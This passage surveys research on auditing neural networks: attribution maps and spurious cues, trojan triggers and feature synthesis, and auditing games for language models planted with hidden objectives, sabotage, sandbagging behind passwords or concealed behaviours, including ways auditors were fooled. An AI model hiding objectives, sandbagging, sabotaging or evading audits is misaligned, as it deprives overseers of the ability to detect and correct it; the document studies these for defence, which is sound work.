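The same paper reports a study with 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, most of whom had some experience of machine learning. They played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each version of a dog-breed network, they saw photographs, the predicted breeds and attribution maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated whether the network was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

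The test included a normal network and four faulty conditions. One network had a randomly reset last layer. Another had learned from entirely random labels, a much cruder fault than the 10% of flipped labels in the earlier test. A third had learned from images in which each dog breed had its own background, such as beagles in a canyon and Great Pyrenees in snow. In the fourth condition, the normal network received outliers, which were breeds absent from its training data.

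The normal network got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three kinds of map. Participants firmly rejected the network with random labels, giving it medians of 1, 2 and 1, and they also rejected the reset network and the one given unfamiliar breeds. But they usually said this was because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because the maps looked odd.

The network with the background cue was a better test of the maps, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training ones, so participants could not detect the fault from wrong labels. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said that the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some would have sold the network anyway. Every participant saw maps, so the study cannot show how much the maps helped compared with predictions alone.

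The outlier result depends on people being able to recognise dogs. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether participants would still rely on the network's labels in a task they knew nothing about. Someone who can't tell whether a label is right can't use it to notice that the network has been given an input unlike its training data.

### Known and unknown cues

The experimenters in the background test knew where to look, but a user may not. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies that situation, using the example of an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

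The team used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted three cues: a small text tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. Each cue appeared with only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty.

Putting a cue into the training data does not guarantee that the network learns it, so the team measured each network's dependence with a spurious score. For a network f, a cue and its associated class c, the score is

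spurious score = P[f(x with the cue added) = c]

where x is drawn from the images that have no cue and that f does not already assign to c. If adding the tag to 200 such X-rays makes the network label 180 of them "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The team counted a network as faulty above 0.85 and as normal if it stayed below 0.1 for every cue and every class. The experiments therefore compare very strong dependence with almost none, which should make the difference easier to find.

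They then compared attribution maps in three ways:

- The known-signal measure compares the faulty network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. High is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty network's map of an image without the cue with the normal network's map of the same image. High is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the user.
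- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of an image that contains the cue. High is bad here too, because the normal network then appears to depend on the cue.

All three use SSIM. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Cue and method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Tag, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
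| Tag, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Blur, gradient | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Blur, Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Blur, guided backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the image contained it, but barely showed the blur. Guided backpropagation scored best on the known tag and worst on the other two measures, so its maps changed least between a faulty network and a normal one.

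A user who sees the tag highlighted also cannot safely conclude that the network relies on it. When the team compared the normal network's maps with the ideal map for the faulty network, the gradient scored 0.56. That is not far below the 0.65 it scored for the faulty network, which did depend on the tag.

The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue. But by their own rule of thumb, an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 means weak similarity, so the gradient maps of the two networks, at 0.37, did differ on clean images. Two normal networks might differ just as much. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the fault left a trace or the maps vary from one network to the next regardless.

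The other two kinds of explanation also depended on the team knowing the cue. TCAV, which measures how strongly a chosen concept affects a class, detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested them as concepts, but missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the rankings for faulty and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps.

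Training-example ranking worked when the test image contained the cue, because more of the top-ranked training images also contained it. But the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image, a common measure of ranking quality, was also higher for the faulty networks, so a user who relied on it would have trusted them more.

In each case, the user has to make a choice that requires already suspecting the cue. An attribution map shows the tag only if the user picks an image that contains it and explains the output for the associated class. TCAV needs example images of the concept. One way around this is to let software propose the concepts, so the team tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups them. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

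The cause-for-concern measure assumes that a user who does not know about the cue sees only images without it. This is a fair assumption for a rare cue. If the cue is common, however, someone who browses enough maps will come across it by chance, and might notice that the network attends to, for example, a text tag in the corner. The measure is therefore too pessimistic for cues that are both common and visible. A less visible cue, such as a blur, may go unnoticed even in images that contain it.

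A practitioner who already suspects a cue can test for it more directly than by using an explanation. One way is to compute the spurious score, which requires only adding the cue and running the network. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a similar check for text classifiers that uses existing examples. It takes training texts that contain the cue but have the opposite label to the one the cue suggests, and counts how often the classifier gives the label associated with the cue. For example, suppose a director's name usually appears in favourable film reviews. If the classifier calls 30% of unfavourable reviews with the name favourable, but only 10% of those without it, it probably relies on the name. A statistical test then shows whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

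### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and left the other group blind. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers with the help of SmoothGrad maps, TCAV, training-example ranking or no explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. The median ratings were:

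| Explanation | Normal network, blind | Normal network, told | Faulty network, blind | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led the blind group to reject the faulty network. In the group that knew about possible cues, only TCAV brought the median rating below the midpoint of the scale. SmoothGrad left it at 3, even though attribution maps could show a visible cue in the computer tests.

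Blind participants who had an explanation gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who had none, and the paper reports these differences as statistically significant. With training-example ranking, however, the normal network also got a 3, so that explanation seems to have made people more doubtful in general. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal network got a 4 and the faulty one a 3. That difference is real but small, and a median of 3 would not stop many deployments.

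Studies that tell participants what to look for test an easier task. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked participants to mark irrelevant concepts in image classifiers that base their predictions on learned or named concepts. The instructions warned that such models pick up false correlations and gave the example of snow behind wolves. For one of the models, the researchers had deliberately added some potentially spurious concepts to the list. The study shows how well people can clean up a model when they know it may be faulty and can see the suspect concepts listed. This is useful, but it doesn't test the step at which the blind group failed.

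### A classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations can contain information about an unknown cue even if people fail to see it. They first criticise the SSIM measures, using a simple task with hearts and ovals. They constructed a perfect set of maps, which highlighted the cue exactly when they should, and a useless set made of noise. The cause-for-concern measure was 0.991 for the perfect maps and 0.996 for the noise. A measure that cannot separate these two sets is of little use for judging real methods that lie somewhere in between.

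Their alternative replaces the user with a second classifier, which receives an explanation and has to decide whether it came from a faulty network or a normal one. In theory, if the two kinds of explanation are equally common, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach is

lowest loss = 1 − JS

measured in bits. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions. It is 0 if faulty and normal networks produce the same distribution of explanations, and 1 if the two never overlap. Real classifiers usually fall short of this optimum, so the team reports accuracy instead, with 50% as the level of guessing. Accuracy has the same meaning for a heat map as for a list of training examples, which allows a direct comparison between methods.

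For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on simple synthetic images of shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind.

With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 99% to 100% of the time on the 3dshapes images and 72% to 83% of the time on the dSprites images. Across the two sets, it was right 68% to 89% of the time with training-example rankings and 57% to 74% with extracted concepts. With Integrated Gradients maps, it did well on 3dshapes even when the image had no cue and belonged to a class unrelated to the cue. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could use to detect the fault.

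This result corrects an overly strong reading of the earlier work. A planted cue can change a network's explanations throughout, including on images where the cue plays no part. The blinded study's findings remain valid because it measured what people concluded and did not depend on SSIM.

However, the test doesn't match a practitioner's position. Nobody names the cue to the classifier, but the classifier has been trained on labeled explanations from 70 networks with the same cue. To reproduce this, a practitioner would have to train dozens of networks with the fault, and anyone able to do that could add the cue to a few images and measure the spurious score. Training the classifier on several kinds of fault and testing it on another would match the practitioner's position more closely. Success would suggest that faulty networks share something a tool could look for without knowing the fault.

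Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) describe a method called OSCAR in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. It needs only three networks. The first is the network being audited, and the second is trained for the same task on data in which a sensitive attribute, such as the patient's sex, is balanced across the labels. The third predicts the attribute itself. For each network, OSCAR divides each image into regions, ranks them by attribution and takes each region's median rank over the test set. If the audited network ranks the regions much as the attribute predictor does, and the balanced network does not, the audited network is probably using the attribute.

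OSCAR can detect cues that people cannot see, such as signs of sex in a brain scan, and it replaces the inspection of single maps with a statistical test. But the user must name the suspected attribute and have data labelled with it, so the method cannot find cues that nobody suspects.

### Stark and subtle faults

The measures of 2022 lacked a figure for how much explanations vary among normal networks. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, make this variation part of their score. They trained 12 reference networks, all ResNet-50s that learned ImageNet with the same settings and different random seeds. Let z be the explanation that a suspect network f gives for an image x, and let z₁ to zₙ be the explanations that the n reference networks give for it. The anomaly score is

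A(f, x) = (average of d(z, zᵢ) over all i) ÷ (average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs i < j)

The distance d is LPIPS, which compares images using another neural network's features and agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. If the suspect network's explanation is 0.30 from the reference explanations on average, and these are 0.25 from each other, the score is 1.2. A method detects a fault if the suspect network's average score over 50 ordinary test images is higher than that of every reference network.

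This is a lenient test. The reference networks differ only in their seeds, so even a small departure should stand out. The formula also includes each reference network's zero distance to itself, which lowers their average score to 11/12, whereas a new normal network would be expected to score about 1. Denain and Steinhardt point out that failing an easy test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it proves little.

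They collected 24 faulty or otherwise unusual networks. Ten belong to families they call stark, which usually reduce accuracy on ordinary images. These learned from noisy images, from images altered to mislead them (adversarial training), or from images with their textures replaced. The other 14 belong to the subtle families, which mostly behave normally on ordinary images:

- Six have a trojan, also known as a backdoor, so that a small trigger in the image causes a wrong label. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most one percentage point.
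- Four learned from images of which 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% had the number of the correct class printed in a corner, as a spurious cue.
- Three never saw one of the 1,000 classes, such as backpacks.
- One learned from photographs with blurred faces.

The explanations came from four attribution methods and caricatures, a form of feature visualisation that targets the activations an image produced in a chosen layer. The table gives the number of networks detected. The fourth attribution method, Guided Grad-CAM, had the same results as Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions.

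| Fault | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Replaced textures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Trojan | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every method did well on the stark faults, but a drop in accuracy would usually have revealed those without an explanation method. On the subtle faults, the best method depended on the fault. Integrated Gradients detected all four networks with a spurious cue but only one of the six with a trojan. Caricatures detected all six networks with a trojan but only one of the four with a spurious cue. A practitioner who didn't already know the type of fault would not know which method to trust.

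No method detected a missing class or blurred faces in the original analysis. When Denain and Steinhardt repeated it with two other versions of LPIPS, guided backpropagation detected one of the three networks with a missing class. With one of those versions, caricatures of one layer also detected the network with blurred faces. These successes depend on the choice of distance, so nobody could count on them in advance.

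The four successes of Integrated Gradients show that a spurious cue can leave a measurable trace on ordinary images, as Cardozo and colleagues also found. But detecting the trace required a dozen networks known to be normal for comparison, which someone who has just trained a large new model doesn't have. Earlier models could serve as references, but a new model may differ from them in many harmless ways, and the score would not distinguish harmless differences from harmful ones.

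### Recognising a trigger and finding one

Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the methods could identify which inputs bring out a fault, rather than whether a network is faulty. For each subtle fault, they took 40 ordinary images and 40 on which the network behaved abnormally, such as images with the trigger pasted in, and ranked all 80 by anomaly score. They measured the ranking by AUROC, where anything between 40% and 60% is compatible with guessing because there are so few images.

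On the trojaned networks, all four attribution methods scored 94% to 100%. Integrated Gradients separated the triggered images almost perfectly, even though it had identified only one of these six networks as faulty. The results differ because the detection test used ordinary images, whereas here someone had already supplied the trigger.

When an image contains the trigger, the faulty network's output depends on a small patch that normal networks mostly ignore, so the faulty and normal networks' attributions differ around that patch. On an ordinary image, which lacks the trigger, the faulty network computes nearly the same thing as a normal one, so a faithful explanation should look normal. Failure to detect the trojan from ordinary images is therefore not necessarily a defect in the explanation method.

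Attribution can reveal the trojan only if somebody finds an input that activates it, and there are very many candidates. Even if the trigger were known to be a 3 × 3 square of black or white pixels in a 224 × 224 image, there would be 512 patterns and 49,284 positions, or about 25 million possibilities. Real triggers can have any size, colour or shape. Some methods try to reconstruct a trigger from the network alone, which is a different task from explaining a given image.

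For the other subtle faults, the attribution methods were less reliable, even with the right images. When 30% of the network's training images contained the spurious cue, Integrated Gradients reached 77% and Grad-CAM 55%. When every training image contained it, Integrated Gradients fell to 42%. Across all methods and faults, 54% of the results were in the range expected from guessing.

The networks with a missing class are the most relevant to outliers, because a backpack is a semantic outlier to a network that has never seen one. For every method, the anomaly scores of backpack images were close to those of ordinary images, with AUROCs from 41% to 67%. Of the 33 AUROCs for the three missing classes, only two exceeded 70%, both for a breed of spaniel. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that caricatures may have failed because classes share most of their features, so leaving one out changes little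 of what the network learns. The explanation of an outlier can therefore look like that of a familiar object, because the network processes both with the same features.

### Later tests with other models and data

Unlike the models in these experiments, newer vision transformers split an image into patches and exchange information between them. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including convolutional networks and several types of transformer. The ranking of the methods changed with the type of network, and methods in the Grad-CAM family were less stable on transformers whose patches all interact. The benchmark has no planted faults, so it doesn't test whether the earlier findings hold for transformers. But because the rankings changed, a method that found a cue in a ResNet-50 needs to be tested again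 before anyone relies on it for a transformer.

The result for known cues has held up better than any other. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) rebuilt the 2020 experiment to check its own faithfulness tests, and reports that they help users choose a method that finds the cue. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in recordings of emotional speech. In recordings that contained a cough, explanations of the faulty model located it with an AUROC of 0.92. In the example shown, the normal model also gave the cough some weight. The paper describes this as reasonable, since the model had probably heard few coughs in training and its scores did shift a little. A user who didn't know which model was faulty would still have to decide how much weight on the cough indicates a fault.

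Later work also confirms that a planted fault needs checking before it can serve as a test. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained sound classifiers on recordings in which a background sound always accompanied the target, such as wind with birdsong. Four of the five models did worse without the background sound. The fifth, trained on barking dogs with a ticking clock, did not, so it had apparently never learned the shortcut. The researchers kept it as a negative control, since an explanation method that reported reliance on the clock would be wrong.

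Researchers have since applied this design to large language models, where the planted fault is a hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models, many of which were also trained not to disclose the behaviour. An AI agent investigates each model with a given set of tools, and its success rate measures how useful the tools are. Some tools that did well on their own did not help the agent. Tools that examine a model's internals were sometimes useful, but the agent did best with tools that use only inputs and outputs.

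As with the audio models, some of the planted faults were weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above that of an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B. The spurious score served the same purpose for image classifiers.

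AuditBench also found that planted behaviours were easier to detect in models that had learned them from synthetic documents than in models that had learned them from demonstrations, so a tool's success rate depends partly on how the experimenters built the fault. The most effective tools had other models write a wide variety of prompts for the model being audited, which amounts to searching for inputs that trigger the fault.

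## Searching for inputs that trigger unknown failures

Explaining why a network mislabelled a photograph requires having the photograph. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li et al., 2023) argues that this limits every explanation method that works from a dataset, because such a method can describe only how the network handles features that the dataset contains. For example, a collection of road scenes without an overturned lorry can't show how the network responds to one. Someone who does have pictures of the failure may learn as much by checking the network's answers on them as by using an explanation method.

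Feature synthesis instead constructs an input. It starts from an output that would worry the user and searches for an input that produces it, so the user doesn't need an example of the failure.

### How feature synthesis works

Suppose a user wants to know what could make a classifier answer "bullfrog" when there is no bullfrog in the picture. The target is the network's score for that class. A program pastes a small patch of random pixels into ordinary photographs and calculates how the bullfrog score would change with each pixel of the patch. It then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this many times. For a patch p, the search tries to minimise

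average of L(f(x with t(p) pasted in), "bullfrog") + λ × R(p)

Here f is the network, L is the loss, x is a random photograph, and t is a random change to the patch's position, size or angle. Averaging over x and t favours patches that work in many pictures. R penalises patches that people would find hard to read, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

Without such a penalty, the search often produces coloured speckle that changes the output but means nothing to a person. A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so the penalty favours smooth areas with few edges. Another approach uses an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The optimiser changes that list instead of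 the pixels, so the patch tends to look like a real object.

The user then inspects the patch. If it resembles a smiley face, the user can paste real smiley faces into photographs and see whether the label changes. This check is necessary because a synthetic patch may change the label through a fine pattern that people overlook rather than through the object they see in it.

### A benchmark of twelve trojans

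To measure how well this works, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by training it for two more passes through ImageNet with a small share of the images altered or relabelled. Each patch or style trojan affected one image in 3,000, and each natural-feature trojan about one in 1,500. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type (four of each) | Example of a trigger | How often the trigger worked |
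|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji in the picture makes the label "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style | A picture redrawn in the texture of elephant skin becomes "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | A fork somewhere in the photograph makes the label "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked in any photograph, and the rest worked only in photographs of one class. For example, an image patch of a strawberry made the network classify a red wolf as a goose but had no such effect on other animals. These class-specific triggers represent failures caused by an unusual combination of familiar things.

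Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch trigger, which made the task easy. They compared each map with the true position of the patch. Their baseline was an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and ignores the network. Most of the methods did little better than the edge detector, if at all. Attribution had done much better in Denain and Steinhardt's tests, which compared each map with those of normal networks, but most users see only a single map.

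The main test covered nine synthesis methods, none of which received an image with the trigger. The seven from earlier work were TABOR (a tool for reconstructing trojan triggers), four versions of feature visualisation, and two ways of making patches. Two were new. One trains an image generator to produce a range of effective patches. The other, SNAFUE, makes synthetic patches, looks for natural pictures that produce similar activations in the network, and keeps those that best fool the network.

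Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and the team kept the ten with the lowest loss. A separate group of 100 people saw each method's images, and a tenth group of 100 saw the images from all nine methods. For each trojan, participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average. TABOR and two of the four versions of feature visualisation showed no convincing benefit. Visualising neurons inside the network helped less than visualising the output neuron for the target class. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through many neurons, and that pictures of single neurons add distracting features. The group that saw the results from all the methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods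 helped people recover the style triggers.

Even these results overstate how well the methods would work in practice. The searches targeted the class that each trojan was known to produce, but a user of an ImageNet classifier would not know which of its 1,000 classes to suspect. The participants also had a list that contained the right answer. However, they were members of the public, and specialists with more time might do better.

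### Specialists find the secret triggers

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two challenges for specialists. The first was to beat the best earlier method, which had led people to the right trigger 49% of the time. One team did so with an improved image generator. The second was to find, by any means, four more natural-feature triggers that the organisers had kept secret.

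All five entries found that a spoon makes the network output "lawn mower". Two of them, the improved generator and TextCAVs, also found the other three triggers, which were a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. TextCAVs does not synthesise images. It is a version of the concept method TCAV that derives a concept's direction in latent space from a word such as "carrot" instead of from example pictures. A language model supplied a long list of candidate words, so nobody had to suspect a particular trigger beforehand.

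Both fully successful entries also compared the trojaned network with a normal one. TextCAVs ranked words by how much more the trojaned network responded to them, which removed each class's ordinary associations. A user without a normal network could not make this comparison.

People still could not identify the style triggers. Casper and colleagues conclude that either current tools cannot make such triggers readable or people cannot recognise them in the results. The triggers were apparently not missed because they had too little effect on the network, since they worked at least 82% of the time, while the secret triggers that specialists did find worked only 18% to 40% of the time. Triggers that people can picture as an object or name in a word seem easier to find than a texture spread across the whole image.

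### Synthetic images and ordinary processing

Feature visualisation is often used more ambitiously, to explain what a neuron does when the network processes ordinary photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it can support such explanations.

If a synthetic "cat" image shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats. The team checked this in every layer of Inception-V1, an older image classifier, using visualisations of its output classes. On their similarity scale, 0 is typical for photographs of different classes and 1 for photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0, so a synthetic cat was about as similar to real cats as a photograph from another class would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

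Visualisations also have a mathematical limit, because they approximate the input that activates a neuron most, and a function's maximum reveals little about its other values. For example, between x = 0 and x = 1, the functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing a neuron's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them doesn't guarantee a better prediction of its response to a new input than always guessing the midpoint. It doesn't even guarantee being able to tell whether the response will be closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

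A dishonest developer can exploit this gap. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy and passes on a different signal for each. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, but its visualisations could show anything the team chose, including the Mona Lisa. A second technique made the visualisations of all 512 units in a ResNet-50 layer look nearly the same without changing the network's accuracy. An auditor who receives a network from its developer therefore can't rely on these visualisations.

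Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming conclusions about it. Searching for triggers fits this advice because the synthetic image only has to suggest a candidate, which the practitioner can then test by running the network on real pictures.

### A hidden objective in a language model

In a language model, the fault may be a tendency that appears only in certain conversations. Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so auditors usually search by writing prompts and reading the answers. Researchers test these searches with auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is.

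Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran such a game in 2025. The model had learned to exploit the supposed preferences of reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide this objective. The symptoms, such as putting chocolate in recipes, looked unrelated, and the auditors had to find their common cause. Three of the four human teams succeeded.

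Sparse autoencoders and other tools for examining the model's internals helped auditors in this game trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a simple search of that data by meaning could lead to the same documents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, and both interpretability tools and data search were key to winning. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. These figures may be too favourable, because the developers had also used this game while building the agents.

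The 2026 experiment removed the training data. An auditor with sparse autoencoders or other existing tools then won less than 3% of the time. The new method, the natural language autoencoder, raised this to between 12% and 15%. It uses one copy of the language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, training minimises the average of

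‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation vector, V the model that describes it and R the model that rebuilds it. Nothing in this formula requires the description to be true, and the method sometimes invents details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check them by other means. Even with the new method, an auditor without the training data missed the objective in about six attempts out of seven.

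Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available language model. Simple methods that used only prompts and outputs failed to reveal the objective, but one sparse-autoencoder feature was active whenever the model followed one of the planted preferences, even though behaviours such as recommending a film and writing needless decimals seemed unrelated. In the original Llama model, however, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual meaning would not have pointed an auditor to the objective. The team already knew the objective and, as they acknowledge, did not test whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't.

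### Success rates in later audits

*AuditBench* broadens the test from one model with one objective to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigating agent makes 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. It ends each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right.

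| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Chat and generated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced openings to the model's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and a change to the activations meant to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

Generating user messages is closely analogous to feature synthesis. The agent has the audited model write the user's side of a conversation, and the result can resemble the conversations in the model's training data. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had it write user messages, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work there. The agent investigated this lead and identified the behaviour in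 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that examine activations helped with this behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, with some exceptions. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 attempts, although two of the prompting tools reached 15. For another model, which cheated on coding tests, the features pointed to competitive programming, which was directly relevant, but the agent didn't work out what to test. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, where a language model that described the differences between models' outputs did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

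Sparse features do better when someone supplies inputs that trigger the failure. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), they clearly identified a planted objective, such as promoting a fictional brand of mousse. But the analysis compared transcripts in which the model was already promoting the mousse with transcripts in which it wasn't. As with attribution and image trojans, recognising the fault in an input that reveals it was easier than finding such an input.

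Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to report their own hidden behaviours. They planted known behaviours in several hundred copies of a language model and trained one small add-on that made all the copies describe their planted behaviours. With this add-on, the agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench audits. The paper reports 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for text completion, so the real lead may be very small.

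The add-on can also reveal a fault without revealing its trigger. Nine other models answered harmful requests only when the requests were written in a secret code. The procedure identified the harmful compliance in 57.8% of attempts but did not mention the code. The add-on also raises many false alarms, because it tends to describe behaviours from its own training that the audited model does not have. AuditBench's scoring does not penalise these false alarms as long as one of ten guesses is right. A user auditing a real model would not know which of the ten guesses, if any, was right.

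Games that include harmless models can measure false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit. A human researcher reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, so the test was fairly easy.

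The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a harder game with worse results, in which models deliberately did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. Neither reading transcripts nor asking the models to admit what they were doing worked. Probes helped until the opposing team added distracting behaviours that triggered the probes. Training a model on a single correct example from the test restored its full ability every time. This training also improved some honest models, so it was more reliable for removing the fault than for detecting it.

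### Planted faults and natural ones

Success on planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trojan usually creates a strong link between trigger and output, which probably makes the trojan easier to find than an ordinary bug. *AuditBench* raises the similar concern that training a language model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of it. Screening can add to the problem. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* worked on all seven models that passed its screening, but this result doesn't show how it would do on the other six.

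Benchmarks can also underestimate a tool. The AI Security Institute notes that its models underperformed automatically, whereas a model that was really trying to deceive its testers would probably have to reason about when to do so, and that reasoning might expose it. Neither success nor failure on a benchmark therefore proves whether a tool will find natural faults. Comparisons between tools are more informative than the absolute rates, though on the hardest group of AuditBench models no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

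A network that fails on a synthetic input, such as an optimised patch, may never encounter anything like it on a road or in a hospital. Casper and colleagues accept this loss of realism in order to look beyond existing data. SNAFUE reduces the problem by using natural pictures, but finding a trigger still doesn't show how often it will appear in use. Frequency matters less if an attacker could supply the trigger on purpose. Artificial inputs can also hide a fault, because a model that recognises a test may behave well until it is in real use, as Treutlein and colleagues warn.

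When a search finds a trigger, anyone can confirm it by running the model. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that there is none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that a search finds such a fault half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%. If the search instead found such faults 22% of the time, the average success rate on the hardest AuditBench models, the chance would fall only to about 8%.

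## Using internal representations to flag unusual inputs

No search for triggers can try every input. A runtime monitor handles untried inputs as they arrive by scoring how unusual each one is and sending the most unusual to a person or a backup system. Many monitors compute this score from the network's activations, because distance in latent space is often a better guide than a pixel-by-pixel comparison to whether an input resembles the training data.

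### Distance in latent space

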